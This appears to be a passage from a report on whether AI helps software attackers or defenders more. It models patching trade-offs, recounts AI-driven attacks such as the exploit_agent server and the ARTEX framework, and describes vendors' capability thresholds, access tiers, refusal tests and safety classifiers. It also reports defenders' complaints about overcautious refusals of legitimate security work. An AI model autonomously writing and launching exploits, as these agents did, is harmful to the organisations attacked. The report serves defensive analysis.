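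The result changes if defenders repair only half of the flaws they find. Attackers then have 0.95 usable flaws at the lowest level of search, 3.75 at the middle level and 4.95 at the highest, and more searching by both sides would never help the defenders. Thorough searching can therefore favor defenders only if repairs keep up with discovery, which they currently don't in many open-source projects.

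### A simple model of one repair

The choice that Rescorla described also arises for each flaw that an AI model finds. The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let r be the chance that attackers would have found the flaw unaided, e the chance that they build an exploit from the patch, u the share of machines still unpatched when they use it, and L the loss if they can attack every machine. Fixing the flaw helps if

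r × L > e × u × L

The left side is the expected loss if nobody fixes the flaw, and the right side is the expected loss if somebody does. The table uses L = 100 and u = 0.3.

| Situation | r | e | Loss without the fix | Loss with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting are both hard | 0.1 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.6 |
| Exploiting becomes easy | 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 | 15 |
| Finding becomes easy as well | 0.6 | 0.5 | 60 | 15 |

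In the middle row, publishing the fix does more harm than good, which was Rescorla's worry. In the last row, attackers can easily find the flaw themselves, so the fix is clearly worth publishing again. But the smallest possible loss there is 15, compared with 0.6 in the first row, so a stronger case for fixing flaws doesn't mean that AI has made anyone safer.

L appears on both sides, so it affects the size of the losses but not whether the fix helps. Faster patching can change whether the fix helps. If only 10% of machines were still unpatched when the attacks came, the loss with the fix would be 5 in the last two rows, and publishing would be better in every row.

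Test results give the two values of e some support. In Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench, where agents could study the official fix as an attacker would, GPT-5.5 fully exploited about 2% of the browser flaws and Claude Mythos Preview 44%. The test had no time pressure or security team, so real attackers might do worse, but the results suggest that e can rise very quickly from one model to the next. Aitel and Geer (2025), in *AI and Secure Code Generation*, expected something similar and wrote that every patch is now "effectively a public disclosure."

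The model leaves out a good deal:

- It has no time in it, so a flaw that attackers would find tomorrow counts the same as one they would find in ten years.
- It ignores the public attacks that follow once someone notices a secret one. Including them raises the loss without the fix in the middle row from 10 to 11.5, which is still below 15.
- It treats all machines alike, although the slowest to update may be in hospitals.
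- It assumes that attackers who lose one flaw give up.

The last assumption is especially doubtful. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's figures for 2025, in which attackers got in through a vulnerability in 20% of breaches, through stolen or misused passwords in 22% and through phishing in 16%. An attacker who can't use the guest book's flaw may send the librarian a phishing email or look for another flaw in the same program.

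### Few flaws or many

Fixing a flaw protects a program more when the program has few other flaws. Suppose defenders fix 60 flaws, and an attacker then finds one of the original flaws at random. If the program started with 100 flaws, the one the attacker finds has a 40% chance of being unfixed. If it started with 10,000, the chance is 99.4%.

Researchers call flaws *sparse* in the first case and *dense* in the second. Aitel and Geer think the most important unknown in the field is whether flaws in real software are sparse or dense. If they are dense, they write, finding and fixing them wastes time and money. The technology blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) took the view that flaws are dense, calling the supply "practically inexhaustible." Its rule of thumb was one serious security bug per 3,000 lines of commercial code, or 10,000 in a product with 30 million lines.

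The calculation for 10,000 flaws assumes that attackers and defenders pick flaws at random, which they probably don't. Rescorla thought it more likely that some flaws are obvious enough for several people to find, while many more stay hidden. If today's models can find only 100 of the 10,000, attackers using those models are limited to the same 100. After defenders repair 60 of them, a flaw that attackers find has a 40% chance of still being unrepaired, just as in the small program. The flaws are then effectively sparse, and the high rediscovery rate that makes it unsafe to keep them secret also makes repairing them worthwhile.

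A better model changes this, because it may be able to find another thousand flaws. Firefox seems to be an example, since OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber found serious flaws there that earlier models had missed. A program that defenders have searched thoroughly with one generation of models is therefore safer mainly against attackers whose models are no newer. Defenders have to search again whenever the models improve, preferably before attackers do.

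### Flaws in new code

Programmers add new flaws while defenders remove old ones. At one serious flaw per 3,000 lines, a team that writes 300,000 lines a year adds 100 serious flaws. If AI tools let the team write three times as much code of the same quality, it adds 300. The code would need a third as many flaws per line to keep the yearly total at 100.

Experts can't tell whether AI-written code is safer than people's code, riskier, or flawed in different ways, according to Aitel and Geer, who say that language models wrote a quarter of Google's new code by the end of 2024. Hamin, Lin and Herr (2024) warn against assuming that AI-written code is more secure, and mention an early study in which one generation of models may have made code less secure. They add that a model might avoid common mistakes but make errors of design and logic that are harder to spot.

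Bruce Schneier wrote in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (Schneier on Security, April 2026) that the programs AI writes on request were still "generally filled with vulnerabilities." He blamed both the models, which have learned from a lot of insecure code, and users who don't understand security. But he expects the models to improve, partly because a model that finds flaws can help train one that writes code.

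New code has one advantage over old code. If the guest book's programmer runs a flaw-finding model before she releases the program, she can add the missing check before anyone installs it. Attackers then have no patch to study and no unpatched machine to attack, so the right side of the simple model is zero. Hamin and colleagues also note that flaws are easier and cheaper to fix before customers have the software. Checking before release is probably the clearest gain defenders can get from cheaper discovery, and it works even if flaws are dense, provided programmers do it for every release.

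### The case for defenders

Defenders usually know more about the program than attackers do. A company's engineers have its source code, its tests and often the people who wrote it, while an attacker may have only the finished product. But anyone can read open-source code, and Schneier expects models to become good enough to find flaws in a commercial product without its source. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) report in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that models can already turn finished programs back into source code. The engineers will still know what the program is supposed to do, which should help them most with logic flaws.

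Defenders may also get the best models first. How much that helps depends on how many flaws they can fix before attackers get comparable ones. With an eight-month lead, a browser maker that fixes 30 flaws a month can fix 240, while a volunteer who fixes two a month can fix 16. Zhuo and colleagues don't expect such a lead to last, because models can leak and other developers can build their own.

A third advantage is that one fix can protect everybody. When the maintainer adds the missing check, every library can get it for free. Schneier describes defenders spreading the cost of searching by sharing what they find, and imagines a market in which everyone who benefits from a patch pays the person who made it. Attackers also spread their costs, since they can use one exploit against many targets. They can do this without anyone's agreement, whereas fixing a flaw that several products share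 often requires all of their makers to cooperate.

### The case for attackers

An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them. Rescorla cites the security researcher Ross Anderson's argument that a large number of hard-to-find flaws therefore favors attackers. In the program with 100 flaws and 60 repairs, an attacker who finds one flaw has a 40% chance that it is still unrepaired. An attacker who finds five different flaws has about a 93% chance that at least one is unrepaired.

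For well-protected software such as a browser, though, attackers often need a chain of flaws rather than just one. Pesoli and colleagues report that in 2024 a broker offered up to $3 million for such attacks on Chrome and $5 million to $7 million for those on iPhones. They doubt that cheap searching will bring those prices down to the cost of running a model, since buyers also pay for reliability and secrecy. The prices predate Mythos Preview, however, and a model that writes exploits automates the expensive part of the work.

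Attackers also don't have to test their exploits. A patch must not break the program for anyone, but an exploit that fails on most machines can still make money. Zhuo and colleagues base much of their argument on this difference. In an example with invented numbers, an agent attacks 10,000 small websites at $1 each and succeeds at 0.5% of them. A criminal who earns $500 from each success takes in $25,000 after spending $10,000. Failed attempts can set off alarms, so being able to tolerate failure helps criminals who attack at random more than spies who want to stay hidden in one network.

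Cheaper exploits would also put users of less popular software at risk. Writing an exploit costs about the same whether a program has two hundred users or two hundred million, so attackers have mostly concentrated on popular software. If a guest book program's users are worth $20,000 to a thief, attacking it is unprofitable when an exploit costs $50,000 but profitable when one costs $1,000. Zhuo and colleagues expect attackers to use such neglected programs as a way into more important systems. Defenders can search small programs cheaply too, but many of these programs have nobody to write the fix.

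Slow patching is the last of the attackers' main advantages, since every delay in installing a fix gives them more time to exploit the flaw. Schneier thinks AI could shorten the delay by writing more reliable patches and testing them on a simulated copy of a company's systems. If so, he expects defenders to have the advantage. He is less confident that AI can write good patches than that it can find flaws, because a good patch requires a wider understanding of the program.

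### The transition and the long run

Several of these writers disagree less than they seem to because they are considering different periods. Happe and colleagues conclude that AI hacking agents favor attackers overall in the short term, because attacks cost less than defense and people with little skill can now carry out attacks that used to need an expert. In the long run, they say, the same tools may bring good security testing to organizations that could never afford it. Schneier expects new software to favor defenders but is much less sure about old software already in use. Pesoli and colleagues disagree with Happe and colleagues about the near future. They think cheaper searching mostly helps defenders, who can use a rough report that would be useless for an attack, as long as somebody has time to deal with it. All of these arguments are about incentives and costs, and none of the papers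 measures whether attackers or defenders benefit more.

The transition is dangerous because twenty years of old flaws become easy to find at about the same time. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 old flaws in a company's products. The company can repair 250 flaws a year, but its new code adds 50 a year. It needs five years to clear the backlog, and during that time an attacker with a similar model can exploit any flaw that remains. If AI doubles the rate of repair, the company needs only a little over two years.

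A better model could restart the process. If one appears after two years and exposes another 500 flaws, the company that repairs 250 a year goes from 600 open flaws to 1,100, more than it had at the beginning. As long as models improved faster than repairs did, the defenders' long-run advantage would be further delayed. It would arrive sooner if models stopped finding new kinds of flaw, or if programmers caught most flaws before release.

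Different products will also get past the period of greatest risk at different times. A browser that updates itself could do so within a few years. Schneier worries more about internet-connected devices such as cameras and factory equipment, because many have no security team and some can't be patched. If a camera's maker has gone out of business, better models can only add to the flaws that attackers know about. The owner can put the camera behind a filter that blocks suspicious traffic, disconnect it or replace it.

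## What attackers have done with AI so far

Attackers are already using AI, and investigators have published some of their findings. The best evidence comes from attackers' own computers and tools. It is harder to tell whether AI produced a particular exploit, and worldwide counts of exploited flaws don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't.

The clearest early case was a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against about 30 targets, and the model carried out 80% to 90% of the operation on its own, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Other evidence from that period was less dramatic. The February 2026 edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, a regular report by the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), described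 attackers using AI to research targets, deceive people and write malicious software faster.

In March, Google's incident-response firm Mandiant said it did not consider 2025 a year when AI directly caused breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. Mandiant investigates breaches, so its judgment carries some weight, but that judgment covers only 2025, before Claude Mythos Preview and the models that followed.

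### A server that turned patches into attacks

The November 16 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a server that the company's analysts found after its operator had left it open to the internet. The server ran a program called exploit_agent, which used several language models. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that the program compared popular web applications before and after their makers announced patches, looked for the patched flaw, wrote an exploit and ran it without needing human approval. Google says it had not previously seen attackers automate both discovery and exploitation "without a human in the loop".

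This is strong evidence that such a system exists and that an attacker was running it. The analysts had the server's contents, including data stolen from victims and a configuration file with comments in Russian. One comment described the purpose of the language model keys as automatic exploitation. Other records suggested the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

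It is less clear how well the program worked, because the server also held scripts for guessing passwords, and the operator could have obtained some of the stolen data that way. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, Kelli Vanderlee of GTIG says the system did gain unauthorized access to organizations. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, describes it more cautiously as "set up to go from a published security fix to an attempted break-in". A person presumably built or installed the system and chose its targets, so "without a human in the loop" describes the individual attacks better than the whole operation.

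### Why published patches suit AI

Suppose the guest book has 20,000 lines of code and the maintainer's fix changes three. An attacker looking for a zero-day has to search all 20,000 lines without knowing whether they contain a usable flaw. An attacker who compares the old and new versions knows there was a flaw and roughly where. According to Hindustan Times, Google says attackers find AI more useful for n-days because there is less code to read.

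Checking guesses takes most of an agent's effort, and the patched version makes this easier too, because the agent can compare it with the old one. If an input makes the old guest book misbehave but not the new one, the agent has very probably found the right flaw.

An attacker also loses less if caught using an n-day, because the software's maker has already fixed the flaw. Someone who uses a zero-day carelessly may reveal it, and the maker will then fix it. N-days therefore suit today's AI attack tools, which Google says "trade stealth for velocity".

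Faster exploit writing shortens the safe period at the start of the exposure window, before attackers have an exploit. It doesn't lengthen the window itself, the time during which a known flaw remains unfixed on machines in use, because that depends on the people who install patches. If attacks on the guest book used to begin ten days after a patch and now begin after one, a library that updates on day five is no longer safe. A library that updates on day 40 was already exposed for 30 days and is now exposed for 39. The change matters most to organizations that patch fairly promptly. Slow ones face a different problem, because automated systems can write exploits for flaws that no human attacker would have bothered with.

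Two cases from this year show how short the safe period can be. In August, attackers exploited flaws in PaperCut, a program that offices use to manage printers. Security researchers used AI to build working attacks within a day after the flaws were announced. Four days after the announcement, a security firm saw an attacker hitting hundreds of organizations, probably using AI to help build the attack and choose targets. In October, somebody published an early copy of the fix for two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, along with a video of an attack. Attackers could then start comparing the fixed and unfixed versions before users had an official patch to install.

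In the PHP case, hundreds of exploits that didn't work also appeared online, most of them probably written with AI. Security teams had to test them anyway, because any of them might have been real.

India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, responded to AI-assisted attacks by asking organizations to fix known, actively exploited flaws on internet-facing systems "within 12 hours where feasible". Verizon's 2025 figure for the median time to repair such devices was 32 days, which suggests that few organizations fix flaws nearly that fast. Some equipment can't be patched at all. Danfoss, which makes refrigeration controllers, said that most of the French supermarket systems that failed in cyberattacks in October were older models that no longer received patches, though AI may not have played any part in those attacks.

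### The FBI's warning about ARTEX

On November 13, the FBI warned that several groups had been attacking organizations with ARTEX since at least August. ARTEX is a free program that coordinates AI agents to break into computer networks. Its developer published it in July and says it was meant for penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems. The developer withdrew it on October 8 after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) lists banks, governments, hospitals, energy companies and law firms among the targets.

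ARTEX has no language model of its own, so its users connect it to one. Cheap Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' installations that the FBI examined. A criminal therefore doesn't need the best model to use AI in an attack, at least against weakly protected targets.

The alert is good evidence that many attackers now use such tools, but its figures are easy to misread. The table shows what each figure measures.

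| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Under three hours from choosing a target to privileged access | The fastest cases, not the average |
| More than 2,250 customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service | Customers whose accounts attackers tried to enter |
| More than 1,600 ARTEX control panels | Installations visible on the internet, whoever was running them |
| About 67,000 people in South Korea | People whose personal data attackers took from financial institutions |

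IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026) makes the point about the three hours. The FBI wrote of "attempted authentication" for the 2,250 customers, according to Yeni Şafak's *FBI warns hackers use AI-powered ARTEX framework to automate attacks* (2026), although Infosecurity Magazine and Hindustan Times both describe them as customers the attackers could get into. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) reports that the security company Huntress identified at least 162 customers that the attackers had compromised. That is still a serious attack, though it is about 7% of the 2,250.

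Attackers' records can also be exaggerated. Amazon caught what it believes were ARTEX agents in decoy systems in October and early November. It could not verify the agents' reports of what they had achieved elsewhere, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026). Google reports that attackers' models have made up details and even targets.

Better software would not have stopped all of these attacks. The South Korean institutions lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password. In the ConnectWise case, the attackers used stolen application credentials. However, the FBI found ARTEX particularly effective against systems that get less attention than a company's main products, such as supplier portals and old services. This fits the prediction that, as attacks became cheaper, attackers would target software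 they had previously ignored.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, which would be between February and May 2027. Google also sells protection against such attacks, and its *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) promotes its AI defense product alongside the findings. It should be possible to check the forecast, but only if Google defines "sophisticated" beforehand.

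### An exploit for an unknown flaw

Evidence that attackers use AI to find zero-days is thinner. The May 11 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it in a mass attack on a popular web-based tool for managing computers. The exploit let someone with a valid password get past the second login check. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and thinks this "may have prevented its use". The attackers' own errors probably also got in the way, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). The case is therefore evidence of the criminals' capability and intent, but not of harm.

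Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. It cited the script's textbook formatting, its many explanatory comments and a severity score that a model had apparently made up. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then had a model write the script.

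Google's second argument is that the flaw was a mistaken assumption in the program's logic. Fuzzers and static analyzers tend to miss such mistakes, but a language model can notice that one part of a program contradicts another, so AI could plausibly have found this flaw. If Google is right, attackers have had some success with the kind of flaw that agents find hardest to confirm.

The May report also describes groups linked to China and North Korea using models to research vulnerabilities. One of them, APT45, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze CVE records and check exploits for those flaws. Most flaws with CVE records are already public, so this was probably more n-day work than a search for zero-days.

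### What the counts of exploited flaws show

In September, a Google analysis of vulnerability data found that disclosures and exploits had both nearly doubled between January and August 2026. If so, a newly disclosed flaw was about as likely to have an exploit in August as in January, but there were nearly twice as many newly disclosed flaws. The exploit count may include exploits that don't work, since the flood of false ones for PHP shows how easily people can now publish them.

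Attackers used an average of 11 zero-days a month in 2026, up from 8 a month in 2025. August had 22. If the average covers January to August, the other seven months averaged about 9.4, only slightly more than in 2025. August could be the start of a sharp rise or an unusual month. Attackers often use several flaws together, so a few campaigns can raise a monthly count considerably.

The September analysis also found that flaws discovered by AI were more likely than others to allow remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs on someone else's machine (Kovacs, 2026, *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*). This could mean that models are good at finding dangerous flaws, or that the people running them look for and report such flaws first.

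Attackers seem to have made little use of the flaws that Anthropic's models found. By November, VulnCheck's list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited contained only two of the 442 CVE records that Patrick Garrity had traced to Anthropic. Garrity takes this as a sign that the "danger narrative isn't adding up".

The number is too small to support a firm conclusion. About 1% of all vulnerabilities catalogued in 2025 were exploited. At that rate, 442 records would include about four exploited flaws, and chance would produce two or fewer nearly a fifth of the time. Attackers may therefore find Anthropic's flaws about as attractive as anyone else's.

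A low rate is also expected when coordinated disclosure works. The 442 records describe flaws that defenders found and reported, often with a fix ready before the public notice. They don't show which flaws attackers have found with their own models. Garrity's figure is good evidence that publishing Anthropic's findings has not set off a wave of attacks, but weak evidence about whether AI helps attackers.

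### How investigators tell that an attack used AI

An exploit works the same way whether a person or a model wrote it, and the victim usually sees only the result. Investigators therefore look for traces of AI use, like the comments in the May script. Careful attackers can delete these, so investigators are more likely to identify AI use by careless ones. Detection is also biased towards tools that generate a lot of suspicious traffic, as today's AI tools do. If some attackers have tools that generate less, they will be missing from the reports.

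AI's role in attacks can also be overstated. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, says in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that every attacker now probably uses AI in some capacity. If any use counts, nearly every attack is an AI attack, even if the criminal only used a chatbot to correct the spelling in an email. It would be more useful to know how many attacks would have failed, or never started, without a model. Hultquist gives a partial answer in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, where he says that attackers still mostly target known, unfixed flaws, but faster and at greater scale.

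Developers can see what people ask their models to do. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that they had used AI at every stage of an attack. But it chose accounts with enough detail to analyze, so the study can't show how common each use is among attackers in general. A developer's records don't cover models attackers run on their own computers, and they usually end before anyone knows whether the attack succeeded. Thieves also break into companies' cloud accounts to use their access to models, sometimes running up more than $100,000 in charges in a day, and the records of that use would point to the victim.

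Prevented attacks are even harder to count. If the maintainer fixes the guest book and nobody attacks it, the fix may have prevented an attack, or nobody may have planned one. This also makes it hard to judge the value of Google's warning in May.

The number of disclosed flaws is a poor measure of harm. By November 9, 93,450 CVE records were published in 2026, compared with about 40,000 in all of 2024. Many of these records accompany a fix, so part of the increase is good news. But an FBI official said in September that the pace of discovery was forcing organizations to patch more often, according to CyberScoop's *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*. An organization that can't keep up may be in more danger than before, even if no attacker has found anything new.

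### Measures that would show who is ahead

Defenders are ahead if most users have the fix by the time attackers are ready to use a flaw. The table lists the most recent values of some relevant measures.

| Measure | Latest value | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from patch to first exploitation | Minus 7 days, compared with 5 days in 2023 | Attackers were gaining before Mythos Preview |
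| Zero-days exploited per month | 11 in 2026, compared with 8 in 2025 | A gain for attackers, largely because of August |
| Share of Anthropic's CVE records that attackers exploited | 2 of 442 | No clear difference from other flaws |
| Median time to fix flaws in internet-facing devices | 32 days in Verizon's 2025 report | Too old to show the effect of recent models |
| Share of machines with the fix when attacks begin | No general figure | Unknown |
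| Share of attackers' zero-days that defenders had already found | No general figure | Unknown |

The first value comes from Mandiant's report of March 2026, so models released since then can't have caused the change. Faster attacks would also matter less if patches reached users faster still, so the share of machines that have the fix when attacks begin would be more informative than either speed alone. If that share were rising, defenders would be gaining even while attackers got faster. Makers of browsers and other software that updates itself probably have the data to calculate it.

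The last measure would show whether defenders and attackers are finding the same flaws. When investigators discover a new zero-day attack, an AI developer could check whether the flaw was already among its unreported findings. In November, Anthropic had thousands of confirmed findings that it had not sent to maintainers after review. If attackers often used flaws from such lists, faster reporting would protect people directly. If they almost never did, even a very long list of repairs might prevent few attacks.

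## Who may use these models, and who decides

Someone who wants to attack the guest book can download an open-weight model and run it without asking anyone. But the developers of the strongest models control the computers that run them, so they can choose who uses a model and which requests it refuses. Governments, especially the US government, now take part in some of those choices.

### Capability thresholds

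Developers usually start from a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they have committed to stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum collected its member companies' cyber thresholds in a technical report, and the table paraphrases five of them.

| Developer and level | What a model at this level can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove a bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations |
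| OpenAI, Critical | With tools but no human help, find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them; or, given only a general goal, devise and carry out a new kind of attack on protected targets |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Anthropic, Cyber operations | Greatly improve or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by discovering new chains of zero-days |
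| Meta, Cyber 1 | Take over, from start to finish, a company network that follows the best security practice |

Google DeepMind's level depends on expected harm, so its staff have to estimate both how much the model helps attackers and what attackers would do with that help. Tests are much more useful for estimating how much the model helps than for predicting what attackers would do.

Anthropic's entry may be out of date, because the company rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic said it had no plans to make the model generally available and first needed safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. The company didn't refer to a numbered level in this decision, its best-known one about access.

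The Forum sees a consensus forming around two dangers: models that let unskilled people carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that carry out whole attacks on their own. It also admits that developers largely use their own judgment to interpret words such as "significant" and "meaningful", which makes ratings hard to compare. Most frameworks give little coverage to skilled, well-funded attackers, even though they may be able to do the most harm.

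### How OpenAI rated its own models

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, a rating it gave as a precaution in February 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol was also rated High.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model at the Critical level. On August 7, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules and extended its monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on September 1. In expert-led tests, Astra had broken out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and had combined several flaws in an operating system to take full control of that system.

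The line between High and Critical is not sharp. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 10, 2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for security work. OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find two flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that together allowed an escape from one of its barriers, a chain of flaws in a popular mobile operating system, and a way to run code remotely on a popular database. OpenAI still rated the model High. That may be correct, since Critical requires success against many protected systems without human help, and people directed at least some of this work. But "many" is not defined by a number, and another company could interpret the same results differently.

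OpenAI can release a model it has rated Critical if it separately decides that its safeguards reduce the risk enough, as it did for Astra. Part of the evidence was a test of attempts to trick the model into forbidden cyber work, in which Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Filters and monitoring outside the model would have to catch the other 8.5% of Astra's requests. OpenAI wrote the threshold, rated the model, ran this test and judged the result good enough.

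OpenAI has reasons to rate a model too low, because a high rating delays sales, and some reason to rate it too high, because "critical" abilities attract attention. It held back a large training run for future versions of Astra until August 28, which counts in its favor because the delay must have been expensive. It also said it would have government agencies and outside safety organizations test Astra, and AISI has since published results. Because AISI measured what the model can do with its cyber safeguards off, those results support the Critical rating but don't show whether the safeguards were good enough for release.

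### From Project Glasswing to three tiers

In April, Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of text, each a word or less) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organizations and invited maintainers to apply through a separate program.

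Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing on June 2, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Many of them work in power, water, health care and communications. Anthropic chose organizations whose software would be catastrophic to lose, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also got access.

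Two hundred organizations is still very few, given that Anthropic itself thought hundreds of thousands of organizations and people would probably need such models. In August, Anthropic made Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, available inside its code-scanning product and started a $35 million fund for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

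On October 6, Anthropic merged Glasswing with a program that had given security professionals less restricted versions of its ordinary models. The table is based on the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Responding to attacks, analyzing malicious software, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorized attacks on systems to test them, and writing exploits | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and bank transfers |
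| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Main evidence | Identity check and a description of the work | A record of security testing, such as an accreditation or a recent credit in a CVE record | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Who reviews it | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, together with the US government |
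| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

All three tiers include the Mythos models. Anthropic forbids some uses in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data and election interference. It keeps records of what most members do so it can look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees a violation. A rejected applicant can reapply to Anthropic after seven days.

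CNA reports that existing Glasswing members are moving into Specialized Access. Anthropic otherwise reserves that tier for a small number of teams, and running a power grid isn't enough to qualify.

The guest book's maintainer can apply for Defense Access as an individual. She needs a paid subscription and a passport or similar document, and may have to take a live photograph of herself. If Anthropic approves her, she can use Mythos to confirm that the check is missing. To write exploits, she needs Red Team Access, which requires the backing of an organization. She also needs another approval to work for a customer, such as a library that pays her to examine its website. From December 15, 2026, Defense Access also requires a login method that resists phishing and no longer allows the long-lived keys that many programs use to connect to a model.

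Filters can't distinguish a maintainer from an attacker when both send the same request, so Anthropic's program requires proof of identity. In the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), a researcher who used an earlier version of the program describes being blocked in the morning and approved in the afternoon. Identity is an imperfect substitute for intent, though, because a registered company can employ an attacker and an approved account can be stolen. The risk of theft is presumably why Anthropic has so many login requirements.

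### OpenAI's Daybreak program

OpenAI developed a similar scheme in several steps. According to AppSec Santa, it limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders on April 30, soon after criticizing Anthropic for restricting access to Mythos. In May, it set three levels of access to its GPT-5.5 models. C# Corner's *OpenAI Unveils “Daybreak”* describes these as standard safeguards for everyone, looser safeguards for verified defenders, and a permissive model for authorized attacks on systems.

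Since August, the program has had two tiers, both open to approved individuals and organizations. Daybreak Blue gives defenders the general models without the filters that normally screen requests about cybersecurity. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained for advanced security research. The company controls access through identity checks, monitoring and signed legal statements. In its August announcement, it mentioned no government role in approving users.

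Red access allows far more than Blue access. OpenAI gave its models a set of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and counted how many they carried out. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only with Red access, carried out 95.0%. Removing the filters made almost no difference because Sol itself was trained to refuse these requests. Blue access gives users a good deal of help with reviewing code and checking patches, but little with proving how dangerous a flaw is.

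Defenders have complained about refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them faced high refusal rates from the leading models. The complaints continued after OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of Red customers on November 5. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites researchers who say the limits on Blue leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

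OpenAI has also tried to reach organizations that couldn't afford the models. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, published on September 3, it promised $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support for essential services. The company hasn't had to show how much of the $1 billion will pay people and how much will be discounts on its own product, which cost OpenAI less to provide than their value at list price.

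### What the public gets

Both companies also sell restricted versions of their strongest models to the public. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released on June 9, share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards, including *classifiers*, which are smaller AI systems that check each request and answer, blocking any that look dangerous. When they block a request, a weaker model answers it.

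Anthropic sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a safety margin. A request to build a chain of exploits is clearly dangerous, while a request to find vulnerabilities could come from an attacker or a defender. The classifiers are designed to block both, along with some ordinary work that resembles them. The margin makes it harder to get a dangerous request past the classifiers, but it may also stop the guest book's maintainer from using Fable 5 to look for her missing check.

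Astra has a second kind of monitor, which checks for actions that the user didn't authorize. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards can interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but if a company has built Astra into its own program, the task stops.

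### Why Claude Fable 5 was suspended

Three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to every foreign national, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic received the order on June 12. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

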